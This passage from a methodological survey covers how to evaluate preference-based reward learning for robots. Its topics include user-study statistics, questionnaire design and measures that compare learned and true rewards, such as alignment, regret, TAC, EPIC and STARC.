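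This is reasonable if the aim is to teach people an assigned reward. But Muslimani and Taylor also found that their method performed about the same with human and simulated teachers on one task, and suggested that their other simulated results could apply to people too. As with the mushroom sums, participants who follow a rule resemble a simulated teacher, so the similarity may not hold for people who have to form their own judgement.

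Hoffman and Zhao warn that researchers can also influence participants by revealing the answer they want through their tone or body language. Ideally, whoever runs the session does not know which condition the participant is in. If that is impossible, one experimenter can set up the condition and another, who does not know which it is, can take over. Experimenters can also say that they did not build the robot and want to know how well it works.

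Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Four Years in Review*, describe a survey in which 60% of participants agreed with a statement and 60% agreed with its opposite. If every statement in a questionnaire praises the robot, the scores will reflect this tendency as well as any real approval. Mixing in negative statements helps, though Schrum and colleagues cite evidence that reversed statements can confuse people and make the questionnaire less valid.

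### How many participants

Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference that really exists. The usual target is 80%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Researchers express the difference in standard deviations, a unit known as Cohen's d. For two separate groups of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, the smallest difference that reaches the target is approximately:

$$d = (t_{0.975} + t_{0.80})\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

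The two $t$ values come from standard tables and are about 1.96 and 0.84 in large samples and somewhat higher in small ones. When $n$ people each try both conditions, $1/\sqrt{n}$ replaces the square-root term, and the unit is the standard deviation of each person's difference between conditions.

| Participants | Calculation | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 25, each trying both conditions | (2.06 + 0.86) × √(1/25) | 0.6 |
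| 12, each trying both conditions | (2.20 + 0.88) × √(1/12) | 0.9 |
| Groups of 64 and 64 | (1.98 + 0.84) × √(1/64 + 1/64) | 0.5 |
| Groups of 15 and 15 | (2.05 + 0.85) × √(1/15 + 1/15) | 1.1 |
| Groups of 5 and 6 | (2.26 + 0.88) × √(1/5 + 1/6) | 1.9 |

A difference of 1.9 standard deviations is very large. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random member of the better group would outscore a random member of the other 91% of the time. On a seven-point rating with a standard deviation of 1.5, the group averages would have to differ by almost three points. Few improvements to a query-selection algorithm are likely to have so large an effect on how people feel.

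*Reporting Power Analyses* calls this calculation, which starts from a fixed sample, a sensitivity analysis. Before recruiting, researchers should instead work out how many people they need to detect the smallest difference that would matter. They often don't, or at least don't report it. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022), in *Have I Got the Power?*, examined 68 papers with human experiments from two robotics conferences and found a power analysis in only five. Two of those five did the analysis after collecting the data, too late to affect the number of participants.

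Collecting more ratings from each participant does not make up for having too few participants. Suppose 12 participants give 40 ratings each, or 480 in total. If differences between people account for 10% of the variation in the ratings, the study estimates the average rating about as precisely as 98 independent ratings would. Treating all 480 as independent would greatly overstate the precision of that estimate.

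Small samples also inflate the differences that reach significance. Suppose the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations and a study has two groups of 15. Hoffman and Zhao put its power at 26%, so about three in four such studies will find no significant difference. An observed difference must be at least 0.75 to be significant, so the significant results will average nearly 1, about double the true difference. With groups of 5 and 6, the threshold rises to 1.37.

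If journals prefer significant results, the exaggerated estimates are the ones people read. Another team may then use them to plan its own study and recruit too few participants. Bartlett and colleagues accept that small studies can be worthwhile, for example when the intended users are hard to reach, as long as researchers report the low power and word their conclusions cautiously.

### Ratings and scales

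A Likert item is a single statement with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. The step from "neutral" to "agree" may differ in size from the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". A Likert scale is a set of related items whose scores researchers add together. The total behaves more like an ordinary measurement, and some of the error averages out. Averaging four items halves the error of a single item if their errors are independent and equally large.

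Schrum and colleagues reviewed 110 papers from the main human-robot interaction conference between 2016 and 2019. Only three had properly designed scales and tested them correctly. The most common problems involved parametric tests, such as the t-test, which compare averages and make assumptions about how the data are distributed.

| Problem | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Did not confirm the assumptions of a parametric test | 56% |
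| Had a flaw in a scale's design or validation, such as too few items | 37% |
| Gave means and standard deviations for single items | 31% |
| Called a single item a Likert scale | 29% |
| Used parametric tests on single items without checking for skew or stating assumptions | 21% |
| Did not correct for several tests of one hypothesis | 11% |

The figure of three in 110 counts minor faults along with serious ones, so it sounds worse than it is. Calling an item a scale does not change a result, and the most common fault is often harmless, since many parametric tests still work when their assumptions are moderately violated. Schrum and colleagues say that their review does not refute any paper's conclusions, and admit that they had not always followed best practice themselves. The missing corrections are more worrying, because an average of 40% of the reported results in the papers concerned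 stopped being significant after a strict correction.

For complex attitudes such as trust, Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four items, preferably from an established questionnaire. The HRI Scale Database rates many of these questionnaires on 13 criteria. Researchers who use a single item should report the median and use a rank-based test, as *CRED* did for its one question about how easy it was to choose between routes.

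### Many tests and late decisions

A study that compares three systems on five measures has 15 pairwise comparisons. If the systems are identical and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. Schrum and colleagues cite a deliberately absurd example in which researchers tested over 200 diagnoses against star signs and found that Sagittarians were unusually likely to be in hospital with a broken upper arm.

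The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. The Holm-Bonferroni version, which *CRED* used, gives the same protection against false positives but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping when a p-value is above its threshold. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, whose threshold is 0.017 for every test. All three are significant under Holm-Bonferroni, whose thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05.

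Researchers can also give themselves extra chances of a significant result by not choosing one measure of success in advance. Muslimani and Taylor report that their method did significantly better than PEBBLE on both tasks in either final performance or performance over all of training. With a 5% significance threshold and two independent measures, a method with no real effect has an almost 10% chance of a significant result on at least one. These two measures overlap, so the chance is probably lower, but still above 5%.

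A one-sided test checks for a difference in only one direction, which makes it easier to reach significance in that direction. If the result goes the expected way, a two-sided p-value of 0.08 becomes 0.04. This is legitimate only if the researchers chose the test in advance and would treat any result in the other direction, however large, as no evidence of a difference. That is hard to justify for a new teaching method, which could easily turn out worse than the old one.

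Preregistration deals with these problems by recording the decisions before data collection starts. Hoffman and Zhao list the hypotheses, procedure, sample size, exclusion rules and statistical tests as items to record. A preference-learning study should also fix the main measure of reward recovery and the number of answers after which to calculate it, because one algorithm may lead after 10 answers and another after 50. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards if they report that work as exploratory. They should not look at the results and then recruit more people until a difference becomes significant.

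### When there is no significant difference

A non-significant result may mean that two systems are alike or that the study was too small to tell them apart, as with the demographic groups in Muslimani and Taylor's study. To show that two systems are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below its negative. At the 5% level, the systems count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the margin and its negative.

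Suppose researchers measure workload from 0 to 100 and decide that a difference of up to 10 points does not matter. Twelve people try both systems, and the average difference is 2 points with a standard error of 8. The ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.8, but this is not strong evidence that the systems are equal, because the 90% confidence interval runs from −12 to 16 and so includes differences of more than 10 points. With 48 people and the same average and spread, the standard error would be 4 and the interval would run from about −5 to 9, within the 10-point limit.

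Even if the two systems were identical, an equivalence test with 12 participants would need a margin of about 0.9 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of passing. The p-value of 0.985 for workload in the 12-person coffee study is therefore not enough to show that the conditions were equally demanding.

### What a report should state

- The comparison system, and how much data, feedback and teaching time each system received.
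- Whether each person tried one condition or several, in what order, and how the researchers assigned them.
- How many people the researchers recruited and excluded, the reasons for exclusion, and the participants' relevant experience.
- The exact instructions, and whether the experimenter knew the condition.
- How the researchers chose the sample size, and the smallest difference they could expect to detect.
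- The main outcome, every other outcome they tested, and any correction for multiple tests.
- The size of each difference with a confidence interval, whether or not it was significant.
- The margin behind any claim that two systems are equal.
- Which of these decisions they made before seeing the data.

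## Scoring how closely the learned reward matches

Researchers who have a ground truth can compare its weights with those of the learned reward, compare the behaviour the two rewards produce, or check the learned reward's predictions against people's choices. These scores can disagree badly, even for the same reward on the same task.

### Comparing the weights

Weight alignment is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights $\hat{w}$ and the ground-truth weights $w^*$:

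$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\hat{w} \cdot w^*}{\lVert \hat{w} \rVert \, \lVert w^* \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies each learned weight by the matching true weight and adds the results. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two weight vectors, so only the proportions between weights affect the score. A score of 1 means the proportions are identical, and −1 means they are identical but with every sign reversed. In the coffee example, the true weights were 1 for the laptop and 2 for the person, and the system swapped them, so the alignment is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5), or 0.8.

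The other common measure is the mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between corresponding weights. For the swapped weights it is 1. Unlike alignment, it depends on scale. The arm would take the same routes with weights of 10 and 20 as with weights of 1 and 2, and the alignment between the two sets is 1, but their mean squared error is 202.5. Researchers who use this measure should first rescale both sets of weights to the same length.

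A learned reward can have an alignment of 0.8 and still produce behavior that spills hot coffee on someone's lap. Alignment is high whenever the signs of the weights are known in advance. For example, two lists of eight weights, each picked at random between 0 and 1, have an average alignment of about 0.75, so a score needs a baseline for comparison.

Both measures require the ground-truth weights, and the learned and true rewards must use the same features. Neither measure works for a neural network, because its internal weights don't correspond to the ground-truth weights.

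### Comparing the behaviour

Behaviour measures start from the trajectory that scores highest under the learned reward, $\hat{\xi}$, and the one that scores highest under the ground truth, $\xi^*$. They then score both with the ground-truth reward $R^*$:

$$\text{relative reward} = \frac{R^*(\hat{\xi})}{R^*(\xi^*)} \qquad \text{behaviour regret} = R^*(\xi^*) - R^*(\hat{\xi})$$

If the arm can take only routes A and B, the swapped weights choose B, which is worth 2 to the user, while A is worth 3. The relative reward is therefore 0.67 and the regret is 1. If route C is also available, both sets of weights choose it, so the relative reward is 1 and the regret is 0, even though the swapped weights are just as wrong as before.

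Behaviour regret differs from the regret in Knox and colleagues' preference model, which describes how good the decisions in a single clip were. When calculating relative reward, researchers invert the ratio if every reward is negative, and they have to rescale first if some are positive and some negative.

These measures need a ground truth and a way to find the best trajectory. Finding that trajectory for a complex task means training a policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that if the policy behaves badly, the training may have failed even though the reward is fine.

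### Comparing predictions with choices

Prediction measures need only a person's held-out choices. Accuracy is the share of those choices in which the learned reward gives the chosen option the higher total. Log-likelihood also takes account of how confident the predictions were:

$$\text{log-likelihood} = \sum_i \log P(\text{choice}_i \mid \hat{w})$$

Suppose the user picks A over B. The correct weights give that choice a probability of 73%, which contributes −0.31 to the sum. The swapped weights give it 27%, which contributes −1.31. Scores closer to zero are better.

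If the system learned weights of 10 and 20, it would rank A and B correctly but assign almost 100% probability to the user picking A. A single choice of B would then add −10 to the log-likelihood, compared with −1.31 under the correct weights. Log-likelihood can therefore detect overconfidence that accuracy and alignment miss.

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) used log-likelihood in their user studies because they had no ground truth for real participants. They caution that it has no direct interpretation, so it is mainly useful for comparing methods. It also depends on how much noise the model assumes in people's answers, because a model that assumes a lot of noise is penalized little for a wrong prediction.

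Their simulations show how far the other measures can diverge. On a driving task with ten features, simulated users answered 20 queries by using a slider to indicate how strongly they preferred one option. Average alignment reached only 0.86, but relative reward reached 1, which means the system found the best driving behavior without learning the right weights.

### Why different rewards can produce the same behaviour

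Some changes to a reward function make no difference to what an agent should do. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one. Another is potential shaping, which assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and rewards the agent for moving to states with higher numbers:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose there is no discounting and $\Phi$ rises from 0 where the cup starts to 5 at its destination. Moving towards the destination earns a bonus and moving away loses it, so every complete trip gains 5. Route A now scores 8 and route B scores 7. A still scores 1 more than B, so the Bradley-Terry model still gives it a 73% chance of being preferred.

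Comparisons between complete trips cannot reveal that bonus, however many there are, so this kind of data cannot determine the reward exactly. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is also harmless in a task that never ends, but not in one the agent can end, such as the delivery task.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment. They may differ by positive scaling, by potential shaping, and by how they divide reward among an action's possible outcomes, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Any other difference changes the ranking of some policies.

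Many more rewards agree on the best behaviour in one scene. If only routes A and B are available, the system will choose A as long as it puts more weight on the person than on the laptop, even if it has not learned that the ratio is two to one.

An error in the learned reward that does no harm in one environment can lead to bad behavior in another. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent behaves perfectly while it can reach A. If A becomes unreachable, it chooses C, the user's worst outcome.

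### Two estimates with the same alignment

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, show how weight and behaviour measures can disagree in a small path-planning problem. A robot moves across a flat area at constant speed and can choose how tightly to turn. The reward penalises path length and jerkiness, a proxy for discomfort or risk. The user cares equally about both, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5).

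Suppose one system learns (0.4, 0.6) and another learns (0.6, 0.4). Both have an alignment of 0.98 and a mean squared error of 0.01. Wilde and Alonso-Mora had the robot plan a path with each set of weights, in two scenes with different destinations:

| Weights | Reward to user, scene 1 | Relative reward, scene 1 | Reward to user, scene 2 | Relative reward, scene 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (0.5, 0.5) | −5.84 | 1 | −3.39 | 1 |
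| Estimate (0.4, 0.6) | −5.92 | 0.98 | −3.56 | 0.95 |
| Estimate (0.6, 0.4) | −6.36 | 0.92 | −3.39 | 1 |

(The published table gives the last figure as 0.1, but the regret beside it is 0, so it must be 1.)

The first estimate is better in scene 1, and the second is better in scene 2, where it loses no reward. Alignment does not distinguish between them, and a researcher who tested only one scene would choose the estimate that does worse in the other. Small changes in the weights may have no effect on the path until the planner suddenly switches to a different one, such as a path around the other side of an obstacle.

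Wilde and Alonso-Mora then prove two worst-case results. For any alignment below 1, there is no limit to how much reward the user could lose. And even when the relative reward is good in a training scene, it could be arbitrarily close to 0 in a test scene.

The first theorem concerns absolute loss, which grows with the size of the task, so it is less alarming than it sounds. If a path is a thousand times longer, the same mistake produces a thousand times the loss. In proportional terms, the estimates in the example are much safer. When both features are penalties, the user's total penalty on a path planned with either estimate is at most 1.5 times that of the best path.

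The second theorem matters more in practice. Testing a robot in a kitchen with nobody in it cannot reveal that it has learned to put no weight on people. The robot will get a perfect score there but may get a terrible one when somebody walks in.

To see how common such problems are, Wilde and Alonso-Mora simulated three tasks: navigation, driving, and a robot arm that serves drinks. For each task they drew 100 random sets of weights, picked some as users, and treated all 100 as possible estimates of what those users wanted. They repeated this until they had 1,000 combinations of user and scene. These are the average correlations:

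| Task | Alignment with relative reward | Relative reward in training scene with test scene |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Driving | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Serving drinks | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Individual cases differed widely from the averages, with the correlation between alignment and relative reward ranging from −0.39 to 0.96. For some users, almost any estimate with an alignment above 0.5 led to near-optimal behaviour. Even in the drinks task, where training scores usually predicted test scores well, the correlation was sometimes negative.

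The estimates were random rather than learned. A learning system's estimates should cluster nearer the truth, where the relationship could be stronger or weaker. Still, the results are a good reason to report behaviour in several scenes not used in training. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest deliberately including some difficult ones.

### Comparing rankings with TAC

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not require a ground-truth reward. A person ranks some trajectories, the researchers rank the same trajectories by their total reward, and TAC measures how well the two rankings agree. It is an application of a standard statistic, Kendall's tau-b:

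$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs that are tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that are tied only for the person.

Suppose a person prefers one trajectory in each of 10 pairs. The reward ranks 7 pairs the same way as the person and 2 the opposite way, and it gives equal totals to the trajectories in the last pair. TAC is (7 − 2) / √(10 × 9), or about 0.53. If the reward had matched the person on one more of the 2 pairs it ranked the opposite way, TAC would be about 0.74, so a score from so few pairs is very imprecise.

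If there are no ties, TAC is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the two measures contain the same information. In the driving example, the reward's ranking differs from a cautious person's on only one of six pairs, because it places a policy that crashes one time in ten above leaving the car parked. Its TAC is 0.67 and its accuracy is 83%, but neither score reflects how serious that mistake is.

Potential shaping and positive scaling do not affect TAC, provided that the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or have start states drawn from the same distribution. The person does not need to compare every pair. In a four-by-four grid world, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores from 12 trajectories, which make only 66 pairs, correlated highly with scores from 1,200. A more complicated task would probably need more than 12 trajectories.

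Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) also use TAC to train reward models in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They replace the count of agreements with a smooth approximation and train the models to maximise it. A high TAC on the training pairs is then no evidence of success, so researchers need to test the models on new pairs. In both papers, people also received TAC scores to help them choose or adjust rewards.

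### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

If researchers have both reward functions in full, they can compare them directly without training a policy. The best-known method is Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It works on transitions (single steps from one state to the next) and has two stages.

The first stage removes the effect of potential shaping by converting each reward $R$ into a standard form:

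$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\, \bar{m}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the average reward for a step out of state $x$ when the action and the next state are random, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over random states. If a designer has raised the potential of state $s$, the first term falls by that amount and so does $m(s)$, and subtracting one from the other cancels the change. The second stage takes the correlation $\rho$ between the standardised rewards over a sample of transitions and turns it into a distance:

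$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this is a pseudometric because the distance can be 0 between functions that are not identical.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze task, using transitions from random movements. A reward learned from simulated preferences had an EPIC distance of 0.07 from the true reward, and a policy trained on it scored −5.6, compared with −5.2 for a policy trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and policies trained on them scored −27 and −31.

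They also prove that a small distance limits the regret, even in untried environments. But the limit is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, a distance of 0.01 still allows a regret of at least 16 times the typical reward for one step. The limit is higher if the sample under-represents the transitions the trained policies make.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC's first stage because it can evaluate a learned reward on transitions unlike any in its training data, where the reward's values may be meaningless. The paper proposes an alternative that accounts for how the environment moves from state to state.

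Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances, called STARC, that also removes the third harmless difference, how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes. They prove that a STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, and that EPIC gives neither under their definition of regret, which covers every pair of policies and not only the best ones. A small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for low regret (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

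A STARC distance has the drawback of applying to only one environment, whereas EPIC doesn't depend on how the environment works. STARC is probably the better choice when researchers know exactly where a robot will operate, and EPIC when the surroundings may change.

Neither method helps much when participants teach their own preferences, because there is no second reward function to compare with the learned one. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in for the true reward on a large set of human data. The learned reward's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's own error, but researchers seldom know the size of that error.

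### Testing for a pass or a fail

Sometimes evaluators only need to know whether a robot is good enough to use. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test. They count a policy as aligned if, from every state, its expected reward under the person's reward function is within a chosen margin of the best possible. With a margin of zero, the policy must be optimal.

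For linear rewards, each test question rules out some of the possible weights. In the coffee example, route A has features (1, 1) and route B has (2, 0). A robot that prefers A must have weights that satisfy

$$\hat{w} \cdot [(1,1) - (2,0)] > 0$$

which means that its weight on the person is greater than its weight on the laptop. The swapped weights fail. A question about A and C checks only that the weight on the laptop is positive, so the swapped weights pass. A good test combines enough questions to exclude every set of weights that would produce bad behaviour, and leaves out any that add nothing.

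Such tests can be very short. In one grid world, the robot has to reach a goal worth 50 across ordinary cells that each carry a penalty of 1, while avoiding water, which carries a penalty of 50. The test needs only two questions, one checking that the robot prefers reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary cells, and the other that it prefers ordinary cells to water.

Brown and colleagues also tried a simulated driving task, where they built the test from a person's answers to questions because a real person cannot write down their reward function. With a simulated person, one test classified every reward correctly using 6 of the 100 questions the person had answered. In a pilot with real human answers, accuracy was 72%.

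The proofs assume that the robot acts perfectly on its own reward and that its reward uses the same features as the person's. If the person cares whether the cup is full but the robot's reward has no feature for that, the robot could pass the test and still spill the coffee. Brown and colleagues reply that some newer robots can detect when their features do not explain a person's feedback and ask about what is missing. A pass-or-fail result also does little to help researchers compare two imperfect systems.

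### Choosing the test pairs

A learned reward can predict almost all held-out choices and still be useless for training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 simulated preferences for each of three robot tasks. They then trained policies on the learned and true rewards:

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
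|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the example trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction, when it should have rewarded getting closer to the mouth. The two rules are equivalent until the spoon reaches the mouth, but after that the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the person's head. The held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, so few of them could expose the error.

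In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one, so poor policy training did not cause the failures. This suggests an easy addition to any held-out test. After training a policy on the learned reward, researchers can ask people to choose between its behaviour and that of a competent alternative, then check whether the reward ranks the two the same way.

The same problem affects distances between rewards. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage that matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than reaching the real goal does. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was only 0.00005 on transitions from an expert policy, 0.017 on transitions from random movements, and 0.397 on a mixture of the two, which reached the spot much more often. A policy trained on Mirage did about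 as badly as one trained on the worst of the learned rewards.

Test pairs therefore need to include bad behaviour, especially behaviour that looks good at first. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that robotics has too little data on bad behaviour, because failures are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, and researchers often discard those they have. They tested three general-purpose reward models, which score how well a robot in a video is carrying out a written instruction. The videos and human scores came from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites run robots on everyday tasks.

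The models put 72% to 77% of pairs in the same order as the human evaluators when the task was picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% when it was tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50%. The models tended to reward visible progress even when something had gone wrong. In one video, a robot spills some nuts beside the plate while pouring them from a cup, and two of the models keep raising their scores throughout.

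A common test of such models would miss this because it checks whether the predicted scores rise in step with the frames of a successful video. A model could do well just by recognising progress. Tian and colleagues point out that without failures, researchers cannot tell how often a model rates bad behaviour as good.

Their accuracy figures may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. They counted every pair that the evaluator scored differently, so a pair scored 71 and 70 out of 100 mattered as much as one scored 100 and 0. If the harder tasks had more near-ties, some of the decline in accuracy would reflect how close the attempts were. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs with large and small score differences would help.

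Tian and colleagues also gave one model examples of failure before it scored new videos. Written descriptions alone made little difference. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for the failures improved it by about 10% on the hardest ones. The descriptions came from evaluators' comments on the same tasks, so the gains may be smaller on tasks the evaluators have not commented on.

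For a study like the coffee task, a reasonable set of test pairs would include routes that force a choice between the laptop and the person, routes that fail only at the end, and routes that score highest under the learned reward. Some pairs should come from a rearranged table. Researchers should choose all the pairs before they see which system does better.

### Matching the measure to the claim

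Studies of people's own preferences usually have to use held-out choices, TAC or a pass-or-fail test built from the person's answers, because the other measures need a ground-truth reward. Studies that assign participants a reward can use any of the measures, and should normally report behaviour regret as well as weight alignment.

| Claim | Suitable measure | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The system learned the assigned weights | Weight alignment, with a baseline | True weights and shared features |
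| The robot behaves well in this scene | Relative reward or behaviour regret | True reward and a planner or trained policy |
| The robot will behave well elsewhere | Behaviour regret in many new scenes | The same, plus varied and difficult scenes |
| The reward predicts this person's choices | Accuracy and log-likelihood | Held-out choices, some of them repeated |
| The reward ranks behaviour as this person does | TAC | The person's ranking of varied trajectories |
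| The reward is close to the true one, apart from harmless differences | EPIC or STARC | Both reward functions and broad coverage |
| The robot meets a set standard | Value alignment verification | Shared features and a robot that acts on its reward |
| The reward is safe to train on | Behaviour regret, plus human judgements of the trained policy | Failures and the trained policy's own behaviour among the test cases |

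## Asking people about ease of use, satisfaction and trust

Researchers use an established questionnaire or write a few questions of their own to find out how participants felt about teaching the system, which regret and TAC don't measure.

| Questionnaire | Example item | Score |
|---|---|---|
| System Usability Scale (SUS) | "I think I would like to use this system frequently" | Ten items, converted to a total from 0 to 100 |
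| Perceived ease of use | "I find the robot easy to teach" | Average of four items |
| Perceived behavioural adaptation | "The robot's behavior has changed over time because of my interaction with it" | Average of four items |
| Fluency, which includes perceptions of the robot | "The robot was unintelligent" | Each item from 1 to 7 |
| Trust in Automation Scale | "I am wary of the system" | Average of 12 items, with the negative ones reversed |

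### The System Usability Scale

The System Usability Scale (SUS) has ten statements, each with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5). The odd-numbered statements are positive and the even-numbered ones are negative. Researchers subtract 1 from each answer to a positive statement, and subtract each answer to a negative statement from 5. They then add up the results and multiply the total by 2.5.

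Suppose someone who has just taught the coffee-carrying arm answers 4, 2, 4, 3, 5, 2, 4, 2, 4, 2. The positive statements contribute 3 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 16 and the negative ones contribute 3 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 14. The total is 30, so the SUS score is 30 × 2.5 = 75.

A System Usability Scale (SUS) score is not a percentage. The average industrial product scores about 68, and a product that scores 75 does better than at least 70% of them. But those norms are a weak guide to what counts as a good score for teaching a robot.

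The first statement in the System Usability Scale, about using the system frequently, is awkward for a robot that people may need to teach only once. Researchers can drop one statement if they multiply the summed item scores by 100/36 instead of 2.5. If they keep the old multiplier, the maximum score is 90 instead of 100. In a set of 9,156 completed questionnaires, the average score for every nine-item version was within one point of the full version's.

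Individual scores can change more. Without the fourth statement, the person in the example would score 77.8. Dropping the first statement barely changes the total, but it removes the only statement directly about future use.

Because the statements alternate between positive and negative, the respondent or the researcher makes an error in about 13% of questionnaires. The word "cumbersome" in the eighth statement confuses about one person in ten, so many researchers replace it with "awkward".

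Tests on large samples have shown that the SUS tolerates these changes. Most of the scales used in preference-learning studies lack such evidence, so researchers who reword or drop items can't assume that their scores are comparable with those from other studies.

### Cronbach's alpha

Researchers who average several items usually report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to those items go together. If the items vary by similar amounts, it is approximately

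$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

where $k$ is the number of items and $\bar{r}$ is the average correlation between them. Researchers commonly treat 0.7 as the minimum.

Alpha rises with the number of items. If the average correlation between items is 0.5, four items give an alpha of 0.80 and ten give 0.91. Alpha also rises when items repeat one another. A scale that asked four times, in slightly different words, whether the robot was friendly would have a very high alpha. Alpha is therefore evidence of one kind of reliability, but it does not show what the scale measures.

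### A reliable measure of perceived adaptation

In the study in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, 14 participants aged 19 to 32 taught a robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon. They also taught a small robot called Blossom to express happiness, sadness and anger through gestures. In each query, they ranked three behaviours from worst to best.

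The study compared three ways of choosing those behaviours:

- Information gain picks options whose ranking should reveal most about the person's weights. The options tend to be very different from one another, and many are bad.
- CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, generates new options near those the person ranked highly. The options improve over time but can be hard to tell apart.
- CMA-ES-IG, the new method, generates candidates as CMA-ES does and then picks the most informative of them.

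The researchers first tested the methods on 100 simulated users, who each ranked four options 30 times. They measured weight alignment, behaviour regret and the quality of the options, which is their average reward under the user's true weights. These figures summarise the whole learning process:

| Method | Alignment, 8 features | Regret, 8 features | Quality, 8 features | Alignment, 32 features | Regret, 32 features | Quality, 32 features |
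|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.848 | 0.331 | −0.001 | 0.374 | 2.115 | 0.003 |
| CMA-ES | 0.834 | 0.479 | 0.688 | 0.488 | 1.876 | 0.450 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.828 | 0.393 | 0.746 | 0.517 | 1.453 | 0.527 |

With 32 features, the new method learned best and showed the best options. With eight features, information gain learned slightly better, but the options it showed were no better than random ones.

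The real participants spent five minutes with each method on each robot. They then rated four statements about ease of use and four about adaptation on a scale from 0 to 8. At the end, they ranked the methods from worst (0) to best (2).

| Method | Ease of use | Perceived adaptation | Overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 5.13 | 4.48 | 0.63 |
| CMA-ES | 4.87 | 4.69 | 0.89 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.50 | 5.18 | 1.48 |

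The new method scored significantly higher than CMA-ES on ease of use (p = 0.016), but not significantly higher than information gain. It beat both on adaptation (p = 0.033 against CMA-ES and 0.009 against information gain) and in the overall ranking (p = 0.022 and 0.009). The paper mentions no correction for multiple tests. With a Holm-Bonferroni correction within each measure, only the adaptation result against CMA-ES would lose significance.

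Alpha was 0.89 for ease of use and 0.97 for adaptation. The adaptation scale has four items, so an alpha of 0.97 implies an average correlation of about 0.89 between them. The correlation is this high partly because the items are so similar. They cover whether the robot's skills, behaviour, competence and intelligence developed or changed, and all four end with the same words about the participant's interaction with it.

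The study did not measure whether the robots learned the right reward from these 14 people. The only evidence comes from the simulations, whose results depend on the number of features. The new method learned best with 32 features, but the arm had four and Blossom had six, so the eight-feature simulation is the closest match. In that simulation, ranking the methods by alignment gives the exact reverse of the participants' ranking. The differences in alignment are tiny, so information gain may not have learned better in the real sessions, but nothing suggests that it learned much worse.

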